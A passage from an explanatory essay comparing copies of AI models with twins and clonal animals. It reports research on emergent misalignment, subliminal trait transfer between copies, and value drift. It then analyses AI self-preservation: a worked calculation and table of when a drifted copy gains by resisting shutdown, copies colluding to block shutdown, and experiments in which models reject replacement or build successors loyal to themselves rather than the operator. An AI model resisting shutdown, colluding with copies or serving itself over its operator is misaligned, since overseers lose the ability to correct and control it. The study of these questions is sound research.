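| 25% | 5 | 0 | 8% |
| 50% | 15 | 1 | 25% |
| 75% | 30 | 1 | 42% |
| 90% | 36 | 9 | 51% |
| 100% | 43 | 12 | 54% |

When Kaplan repeated some of the training with a new seed, the results agreed within the margin of error. But two copies could look alike in one setting and differ in another. The copy whose training was three-quarters harmful was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct answers when reasoning was on, but they differed by 30 points when it was off, as it might be if an operator wanted to save money.

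The copies were further trained only on medical advice, yet they became more willing to seek resources for themselves, and Kaplan asked each question in six different wordings. This looks more like a change in values than a few shocking answers do. Other evidence suggests that narrow training can make a model's priorities less distinct without giving it new ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports how four families of models rated five moral concerns. Before training on insecure code, the models rated care and fairness above authority and purity. Afterwards, most of them rated all five more similarly, towards the top of the scale.

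### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A calculation shows how training on code can change answers about medicine. Suppose a model's carefulness with code is g + s, where g is a general tendency that affects every subject and s applies only to code. Training on insecure code lowers the sum by 2. Because g and s affect code equally, each training step lowers them by the same amount, and each falls by 1 in total. Carefulness about medicine depends only on g, so it also falls by 1, even though no training example mentioned medicine. If the training had also included careful medical answers, they would have kept g steady, and s would have fallen by the full 2.

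Something similar seems to happen inside real models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training shifted a model's internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions. They also trained copies of one model on risky financial advice, varying the size of the training steps in several ways. No variation produced a copy that learned the advice equally well but behaved meaningfully better on other subjects.

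Researchers disagree about what the general tendency is. The new training may be wearing away the effects of earlier safety training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment. Zhang and colleagues also found that misaligned copies tended to do worst on questions where the raw model had done badly before it learned to act as an assistant, though the correlation averaged only about 0.3.

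*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that copies given different harmful lessons changed in different ways. Models trained to flatter users in one field also flattered them in others, and models trained to make things up in one field did so in others. Erosion alone should have left the copies much alike, so the character the examples share seems to influence the direction in which a copy changes.

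### How harmless examples can strengthen harmful ones

The effect of an example also depends on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Another copy trained on these lists never answered in German. But when the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for equally long on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German.

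The same thing happened when the lesson was visible in the text. Clarke and colleagues trained copies on 600 examples in which the answer was an outdated bird name, again with Michael's name in the prompts. About 8% of a copy's answers to Michael then sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got current bird names raised this to 72%. In another experiment, examples of cheating on tasks had almost no effect on a copy's other answers until the researchers mixed in honest examples. Misaligned answers then rose from 7% to 16%, but only when the copy was given the instructions that had accompanied the cheating.

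Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. The 5,000 lists always combine the number task with Michael's name, so nothing in them shows which of the two goes with German. Training tends to credit the more prominent feature, the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The extra lists show that the task can occur without German, which leaves the name. The predicted strength of the effect, from 0 to 1, is:

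- L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of examples that carry the trait, n is the number of clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples match the others, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With q = 1 and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 0.03 for the 5,000 lists alone and 0.76 after adding 100,000 clean ones. The researchers chose those constants, so the close match to the measured 72% isn't independent evidence for the explanation.

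Two copies could therefore train on the same harmful examples and turn out differently because only one also saw harmless examples of the same kind. Comparing the copies on ordinary questions might not reveal the difference. So far the evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier, all trained on data made for the experiments.

### How one copy can change another

A model can learn German from number lists through *subliminal learning*, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team told one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and trained a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student developed a preference for owls too.

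The original theory explains why starting with the same weights helps. Suppose a little training changes the teacher's weights by δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs will then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student learns to match those outputs, its first training step is ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the step size. The part of this step that points along δ is proportional to η|Jδ|², which can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, even if the input is a list of numbers.

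In a demonstration described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a teacher model learns to recognise handwritten digits, and a student model then trains on random noise, copying outputs of the teacher that have nothing to do with digits. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), the student still picks up the teacher's trait, although the theory guarantees this only for the first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change as the teacher moves further from their shared starting point. Copies that had already drifted far apart might then influence each other less in this way.

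Blank and colleagues found that instructing a teacher model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that training a student model on numbers the teacher wrote gives the student a similar shift. When they removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why such numbers usually have little effect on an unrelated model.

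In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo measured how much a shared origin matters. They trained student models on numbers generated by teacher models that each had a favourite animal. The table shows how many students ended up with a stronger preference for their teacher's animal than any control student, and the typical size of the increase among those students. All the models are small Pythia models.

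| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one finished model | 97% | 35 points |
| Same random starting weights, text in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 2 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 1 point |

So copies of a finished model were far easier to influence than models that shared only part of their history. But a weak effect remained even without a common start, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) claims that one is necessary. Copies were also no easier to influence than other models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, rather than only from its finished text.

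Nief and colleagues are more sceptical. In one test, a student model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% for untrained models. The effect also vanished when the researchers trained all the weights, so they call it a by-product of LoRA. That conclusion is too strong, because Tang and colleagues produced the effect by training all the weights of a small model. But a trait that depends on particular instructions is less of a lasting value.

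If a developer trains copies on each other's writing, their shared origin could help by making them more alike again, or do harm by letting one copy's bad trait spread to the rest through text that shows no sign of it. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, student models trained on number lists from a misaligned teacher, mixed with lists from the original model, gave misaligned answers to up to 34% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Identical twins also influence each other, but through words and actions that other people can observe.

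### Training for ordinary jobs

Most of these experiments used examples that researchers had chosen to be harmful or strange. There is little evidence on copies trained for different ordinary jobs. Kaplan's study includes something close to a direct test. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B learned from correct medical answers and another from prudent financial advice, with 6,000 examples each. The two copies differed little or not at all in how often they sought extra resources, though the test could easily have missed a gap of less than 8 percentage points.

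Training on correct advice still changed the models in other ways. After the medical training, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points, and Qwen's, with reasoning off, fell by 31. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and used only 35 requests, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. Correct advice also shifted an internal measure associated with power-seeking, though the copy trained on correct advice didn't seek more power. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift that harmful answers produced. Copies can evidently come to differ a lot internally without a matching difference in behaviour.

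In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths, engineering, law and computer security using six methods, and measured how strongly the models agreed with statements typical of narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness. With three of the methods, agreement clearly rose once training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two of the others produced no significant change. These traits are closer to temperament than to values, and a model that agrees with a callous statement won't necessarily act on it.

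There is better evidence that ordinary examples can change a model's opinions when developers first train it to be an assistant. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of raw language models on one of two popular collections: WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains AI-written examples of following instructions. Neither collection was meant to teach a view on immigration. Training on WildChat raised one small Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Alpaca raised that share by only 1 point, but raised the share of supportive answers by 15.

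The WildChat copy may simply have learned to avoid taking sides, since many of the conversations came from a chatbot known for avoiding them. A finished assistant may also be harder to change. When Bhatia and colleagues went on to train models on people's preferences between answers, the models' opinions mostly moved less, although one method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. None of these studies followed copies of a finished assistant through months of different work and repeated training, which is the case that matters most here.

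### Training examples instead of years

Twins seem to take about ten years to develop most of their eventual differences, whereas two copies of a model can diverge after a few thousand training examples. The content of the examples matters as much as their number. Kaplan's medical copies of Qwen were all trained on 6,000 examples, yet the gap between them ranged from zero to 43 points.

Training can also push a copy in one direction more consistently than life pushes a twin. If each of 10,000 examples moved a copy one unit in a random direction, it would typically end up about 100 units from where it started, because the moves would partly cancel. If the examples all taught the same thing and moved it the same way, it would end up 10,000 units away. In practice, each example has less effect as the copy learns. The timing of shifts also varies. Most of the WildChat shift on immigration came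 in the first tenth of training, but emergent misalignment from insecure code appeared only after the model had learned most of the coding skill.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the traits they measured had changed after 400,000 tokens of training, or roughly 300,000 words, which a person might hear and read in about two weeks. Teenagers' values shift over three years, but there is no reason to expect two weeks of maths lessons to make a person measurably more callous.

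Developers can also reverse divergence much more easily than parents can. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reports on eleven copies of one model, each trained on a different mix of survey answers, from all Republican to all Democratic. Afterwards, their agreement with Democrats on questions where the parties differed ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of the same kind of training, on a roughly even mix, brought all eleven to about 50%. But an even mix left the copies close to their earlier leanings when the training method used comparisons between answers.

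Copies also lack the pull that seems to keep separated twins similar, unless developers add one. One method that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested penalises a copy for answers the original model would have been unlikely to give. This draws every copy towards the same starting point, much as shared genes may do for twins. Copies trained this way showed no significant change in the three traits at any amount of training, though they improved less at their tasks.

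## If copies drift apart, do they have more reason to preserve themselves?

After further training has made two copies of a model different, a developer may want to shut one down and give its work to the other. The copy to be shut down may then have a reason to object that it didn't have when the two were identical.

### Why most goals seem to favour survival

The usual argument that an AI would resist shutdown is that staying on would help it achieve its goal, whether or not it fears death. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow sets out the version developed by Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI. An AI that wants to calculate as many digits of π as possible has a reason to keep running, because it will calculate more of them if it does. An AI that wants to paint a logo on the moon has the same reason to keep running. It also has a reason to keep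 its goal, because it will probably stop working on the logo if someone changes what it wants. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*, meaning that agents with very different ends will tend to pursue the same means.

In this argument, survival is only a means to a goal. An AI that cares only about calculating certain digits loses nothing by stopping if another system will calculate them just as quickly. A copied AI may have thousands of such substitutes, which people rarely have. The argument then gives the AI a reason to keep some system with its goals running, but no reason to care which one. This reassuring conclusion depends on the copies wanting the same things, so it weakens as they diverge.

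### How different does the replacement have to be?

A simple calculation shows how much divergence it takes. Let V be the value, by a copy's own standards, of what it would achieve if it stayed in place. Let s be the share of that value its replacement would secure, p the chance that resisting works, and c the cost of resisting, including any trust it would lose. If resistance fails, the replacement takes over anyway. So:

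- value of accepting = sV
- value of resisting = pV + (1 − p)sV − c

Subtracting the first from the second shows that resisting is worthwhile when p(1 − s)V is greater than c. The table uses the invented figures p = 0.5, V = 100 and c = 2.

| Replacement | s | Expected gain from resisting, before the cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the work stops | 0 | 50 | Resist |
| A copy that has drifted a lot | 0.5 | 25 | Resist |
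| A copy that has drifted somewhat | 0.9 | 5 | Resist |
| A copy that has barely drifted | 0.99 | 0.5 | Accept |
| An identical copy | 1 | 0 | Accept |

The copy switches from accepting replacement to resisting it when s falls below 1 − c/(pV), which is 0.96 here. A fairly small drift in values could therefore cause the switch.

The threshold depends on how much the copy gives up by resisting. If it gave up only 0.1, it would resist even when the replacement secured 99% of the value (s = 0.99). If it gave up 20, it would accept any replacement that secured more than 60%. Having near-identical copies therefore does little to stop an AI from resisting when it gives up little by doing so, for instance when it can move its own files unnoticed. Whatever the copies value, developers can make resistance less worthwhile by making it less likely to succeed.

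You can't find s by surveying the two copies' opinions. They might disagree about a tenth of all moral questions and still run a warehouse the same way, or they might agree about nearly everything except the one question that matters for the job. The share can also be greater than 1. If a successor achieves 20% more, but its different aims make its achievements worth 5% less to the old copy, then s is 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14, and the old copy should welcome its replacement.

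A copy's reason to preserve itself also depends on how many copies there are. If 1,000 copies share the work equally, shutting one down puts only a thousandth of the work at stake, and the downsides of resisting could easily outweigh that. But a developer may want to replace all 1,000 with a retrained version, which puts all of the work at stake. Saving the old weights would reduce the loss only if someone were likely to run them again.

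### Would an AI with random goals protect them?

Gallow thinks Bostrom is too quick to infer that something is rational to pursue because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most sensibly don't try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

To find out what means an AI would use to reach its goals, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent with random desires. Each way the world could turn out, including what the agent does, gets a random score for how much the agent wants it. Before the scores are known, no outcome is expected to score higher than any other. Gallow then asks which choices such an agent is more likely to make.

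Agents have no general tendency to preserve themselves. In one example, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that picks a complete plan at the start is more likely to begin with roulette, because more of the possible plans begin that way.

In many situations, an agent with random desires is more likely to keep them than to change them. Suppose the agent will later choose between a and b, but can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it keeps its current desires, it will get whichever outcome it prefers. It therefore compares the scores of three outcomes: getting a with its old desires, getting b with its old desires, and getting a with new ones. If the scores come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to score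 highest, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. With ten later options instead of two, it keeps them ten times out of eleven.

Replacing a copy with one that has drifted is much like changing its desires, because an agent with different aims will make the later choices. An identical replacement would choose between a and b exactly as the original would. Of the four scores to compare, two for the original and two for the replacement, the highest is then equally likely to belong to either. The probability that the agent prefers to stay in place is therefore one in two, compared with two in three when the replacement has drifted. On Gallow's approach, divergence gives an agent a reason to persist that survival alone did not.

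This effect is modest, and two in three is far from certain. Gallow also warns that the result won't hold in every decision, since an agent can sometimes best achieve its goals by changing them. Real AI systems don't have random desires either. Developers train them, and could train them to put a high value on letting people correct or replace them, which would count against resisting in the calculation above.

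### Can a small difference in values matter a lot?

A copy's replacement might secure very little of what the copy wants, even if their values are nearly the same. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this worry, called *value fragility*, about human values. The claim is that if a powerful agent reshapes the world to suit one set of values as well as possible, the result will be worth little by the standards of a slightly different set. People usually worry that they might dislike the world an AI would make, but an AI might equally dislike the world that people or its own drifted copy would make.

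Whether values are fragile in this way depends on how the copies' values differ. Suppose a copy and its replacement score the same options, and their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. If the replacement picks its favourite option, the original copy gets, on average, 90% of the gain over a random choice that it would have got by choosing for itself. That share is the same whether there are ten options or a million.

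A copy loses more by letting its replacement choose when the replacement can search more options. The best of ten options is typically about 1.5 standard deviations better than average, and the best of a million is about 4.9. The copy's loss rises from 0.15 to 0.49 standard deviations, which gives it about three times as much reason to resist the more powerful replacement. But the loss is about a tenth of the gain in both cases, so the extra power doesn't make their values fragile.

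The result is much worse if the two agents' values agree only in ordinary circumstances. Suppose one copy wants people to be healthy and another wants them to report good health. Both would open clinics and hire nurses, because healthier people usually give better reports. But if the second copy became very powerful, it might find a way to get perfect reports from seriously ill people. By the first copy's standards, s would then be close to zero, even though the two had agreed about almost every decision while their options were limited.

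Some values are much less fragile. An AI that wants at least one paperclip to exist will be content with a world run by an AI that wants as many as possible. Two copies that each give some weight to what the other wants can also do well in a world run by the other. And if a copy can get 99% of what it values from modest resources, it has little to gain by fighting for the rest, unless fighting takes very little effort and carries very little risk.

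Today's copies mostly choose among a limited range of actions, such as how to word a reply or fix a program. For two lightly retrained copies doing the same job, s is probably close to 1, though nobody seems to have measured it. Value fragility would matter more for copies that could take far more extreme actions.

### Would copies that have drifted apart act together?

Divergence gives each copy more reason to preserve itself, but it also makes it harder for the copies to resist together. Suppose a plan to prevent a shutdown works only if 20 copies all stay silent, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 stay silent is only 36%. With 100 copies, it is 0.6%. Identical copies in the same situation would be much more likely to all stay silent or all speak up.

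If the plan needed only half of the 20 copies, enough of them would almost always join. So disagreement among copies is most useful when a single copy can stop a plan, for example by telling a person about it. Developers would have to give copies a way to do that.

Copies with different aims may also make deals. One that cares about medical research and another that cares about wildlife could agree to protect each other from shutdown so that each can keep working on its own project. The prediction in the Moltbook post that agents devoted to different causes would be less likely to take over together may therefore have been too optimistic.

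Human twins offer some evidence that similar minds coordinate more easily. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated siblings of the same age, all 7 to 13 years old. The children answered questions alone, then tried to give the same answers as their sibling without discussing them. Identical twins agreed more than either other group. They may have predicted each other's choices better, or simply chosen alike without predicting anything. Copies with the same weights could have both advantages, and would lose some of each as they diverged.

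A group of copies may have a reason to turn against a member that has changed. If the others see that it would secure only 90% of what they want, they may prefer to replace it with a fresh copy. The gap in values that leads the changed copy to resist shutdown could therefore also lead the others to help the developer shut it down.

Some clonal ants behave in a roughly similar way. *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant* examines colonies in which differences in relatedness shouldn't cause conflict over who reproduces. Workers still attack nestmates that start to reproduce when enough others are already reproducing. By changing the amount of brood, the researchers found that these attacks can make the group more efficient.

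In another clonal species, worker ants kill nestmates that reproduce out of step with the rest of the colony, according to *Dysfunctional reproductive physiology, and not reproductive activation, triggers policing* (2013). This helps the colony keep alternating between reproducing and looking for food. In Rockefeller University's *Ant executions serve a higher purpose, research shows* (2013), Daniel Kronauer, one of the biologists who studied the killings, compares them to an immune system destroying cancer cells. The killings show that having the same genes isn't always enough to keep a group working together. But evolution produced this behaviour, so it doesn't show that AI copies would reason their way to the same policy.

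### Identical values can still conflict

Copies can come into conflict without drifting apart if their goals refer to themselves. If two copies each want "me" to keep running and there is only room for one, they can't both get their way. Their goals are worded identically, but "me" refers to a different copy in each. Two copies that both want a company's costs to fall can work together, because that goal doesn't refer to either of them.

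If a copy has a goal like this, an identical replacement does nothing to achieve it. In the earlier example, s is then 0, the expected gain from resisting is 50, and the copy should resist however similar the replacement is. The argument that copies have little to fear from shutdown therefore holds only if their goals are the same and are about the world rather than themselves.

Psychologists have tested how identical twins handle a conflict between their own interests and their twin's. In Segal and Hershberger's *Cooperation and competition between twins* (1999), 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged about 11 to 83, played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. According to *Altruistic behavior lowers the biological fitness of its bearer*, a section of the online biology textbook Frozen Evolution, the twins sat in different corners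 of a room and each held up a blue marker to cooperate or a red one to betray, 100 times in all.

| First twin | Second twin | First twin gets | Second twin gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperates | Betrays | 0 | 5 |
| Betrays | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| Betrays | Betrays | 1 | 1 |

In a single round, a twin who cares only about their own money does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Suppose instead that a twin values each penny the other receives at w times one of their own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and betraying is worth 5, so cooperating is better if w is more than 2/3. If the other betrays, cooperating is worth 5w and betraying is worth 1 + w, so cooperating is better if w is more than 1/4. A twin who values the other's money at more than two-thirds of their own should therefore cooperate whatever the other does.

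Identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins, and their cooperation increased over the game's 100 rounds while cooperation between fraternal twins stayed low. This doesn't prove that identical twins cared more about each other's money. In a game that long, a selfish player can also gain by cooperating with a partner who will cooperate in return, and identical twins may have been quicker to trust each other to do that. Still, they avoided more of the conflict than fraternal twins did while playing for the same small sums.

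According to a rule proposed by the biologist W. D. Hamilton, evolution should favour helping a relative when C < rB, where C is the loss to the helper's own reproduction, B is the gain to the relative's, and r is the share of genes they have in common through descent. For identical twins r is 1, so a twin's reproduction counts as much as one's own. For copies of an AI, the share of values they have in common plays a similar role, except that it can change after copying.

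People don't follow the rule exactly. In *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017) asked 1,443 Spanish twins, aged 56 on average, whether they would give their life to save their twin's. On a scale from 0 to 10, identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins averaged 7.44. Identical twins share twice as many genes as fraternal twins, but their averages differed by only about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference between women, who averaged 8.21, and men, who averaged 7.14, was larger.

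Identical twins were no more willing than fraternal twins to hit someone who threatened or insulted their twin. The small difference in self-sacrifice doesn't seem to come entirely from knowing that they were identical, because the 152 identical twins whose families had mistaken them for fraternal still averaged 7.86. But identical twins also tend to be closer emotionally, and Tornero and colleagues measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do in an emergency.

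Children's behaviour shows more clearly how wanting the same thing can cause a fight. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, gave 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs of Singaporean twins, aged about 7 to 10, a device for pulling marbles. When the twins had to take turns at winning, fraternal pairs competed more. When any success rewarded both twins, identical pairs unexpectedly competed much more, because they fought over which end of the device to use.

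The identical twins had no conflict over the marbles, since both would get them. They may have fought because both wanted the same end and only one could have it. Loh and Elliott suggest instead that identical twins are less settled about who is in charge. Either way, each twin was fighting for their own position, which a shared reward couldn't give to both.

Amazon mollies can also favour their clones and compete with them. *Kin Recognition in a Clonal Fish, Poecilia formosa* reports that females prefer the smell of clonal sisters to that of other mollies, even if the sisters have eaten different food. According to *Behavioral responses of a clonal fish to perceived predation risk*, earlier experiments found mollies more aggressive towards other clonal lines than towards their own. They also fight genetically identical fish for rank. *The making of winners (and losers)* (2016) describes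 giving clonal mollies repeated wins or losses during their first two months. According to its subtitle, such early contests determine the social structure of the adults.

Like the cloned male mice that fought over territory, these fish can share all their genes and still compete for something only one of them can have. Copies of an AI could avoid competing if they didn't care which of them had it, and whether they care may depend on what they take "me" to mean.

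### How a model's idea of itself changes what it protects

Hao and Ho gave their five versions of each model different definitions of "I". Under some definitions, two copies can be the same individual after they have drifted apart, while under others any change makes them different individuals. The table shows each definition with the models' answers about a deployment, meaning one running installation of a model. Along with the approval rates for identical replacements, it shows how often each version said that an identical deployment was itself and how often it approved of a replacement from an unrelated model series.

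| What "I" refers to | What makes another system a different individual | Says an identical deployment is itself | Approves identical replacement | Approves unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any change to the weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | Not belonging to the family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | A different goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | Different preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
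| One running process | Being any other process | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| No special training | Not defined | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |

By these definitions, a model that identifies with its weights would see a copy that had been trained further as a different model, even if the copy's values stayed the same. A model that identifies with its preferences shouldn't mind such training unless it changed those preferences. A model that identifies with its family should accept a family member that has changed a great deal. So whether drift gives a model a reason to resist replacement could depend on what the model identifies with. This is a prediction from the definitions, since the experiment didn't include partly drifted copies.

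The untrained models don't fit the argument about preserving values. They approved of an unrelated replacement slightly more often than an identical one, even though the unrelated system had different goals and preferences. They may have been deferring to the maintainer who proposed the change, or they may not have thought they had a stake in the replacement's values.

In another test, a maintainer proposed to end one feature of the deployment while leaving the others alone. Models trained to identify with a running process were 52 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject ending that process. The increase was 45 points for models trained to identify with their weights, 27 for the model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for goals. In most cases the models became more willing to give up the features they didn't identify with. This fits the finding in *The Artificial Self*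 that an AI's identity can matter as much as its goals.

Developers may be able to make models easier to shut down by giving them an idea of the self that allows for copies, but those models may also favour having more copies of themselves. Hao and Ho asked models whether to create an extra copy that would bring no practical benefit. The original models approved 15% of the time. Versions that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences approved 42% to 53% of the time, compared with 24% for those that identified with one running process.

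Some versions of the models also favoured successors like themselves. In one scenario, an operator asked a model to develop a more capable successor, and the model had to decide whom the successor would serve. In 96% of cases, the original models chose a successor that would follow the operator. Versions that identified with their goal, preferences or family did so in only 41% to 46% of cases. When they chose otherwise, they most often made the successor a continuation of themselves.

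The original models also protected their preferences when the survival of those preferences depended on their choice. When Hao and Ho told them that no backup would remain and asked them to choose a successor's settings, they gave the successor their own preferences in 98% of answers. This is the clearest sign in the experiment of the desire preservation that Gallow's analysis predicts, and it appeared without any special training about the self. But these choices were hypothetical too, and each trained version came from a single training run. No model had to give anything up to protect its preferences or act against anyone who wanted to change them.
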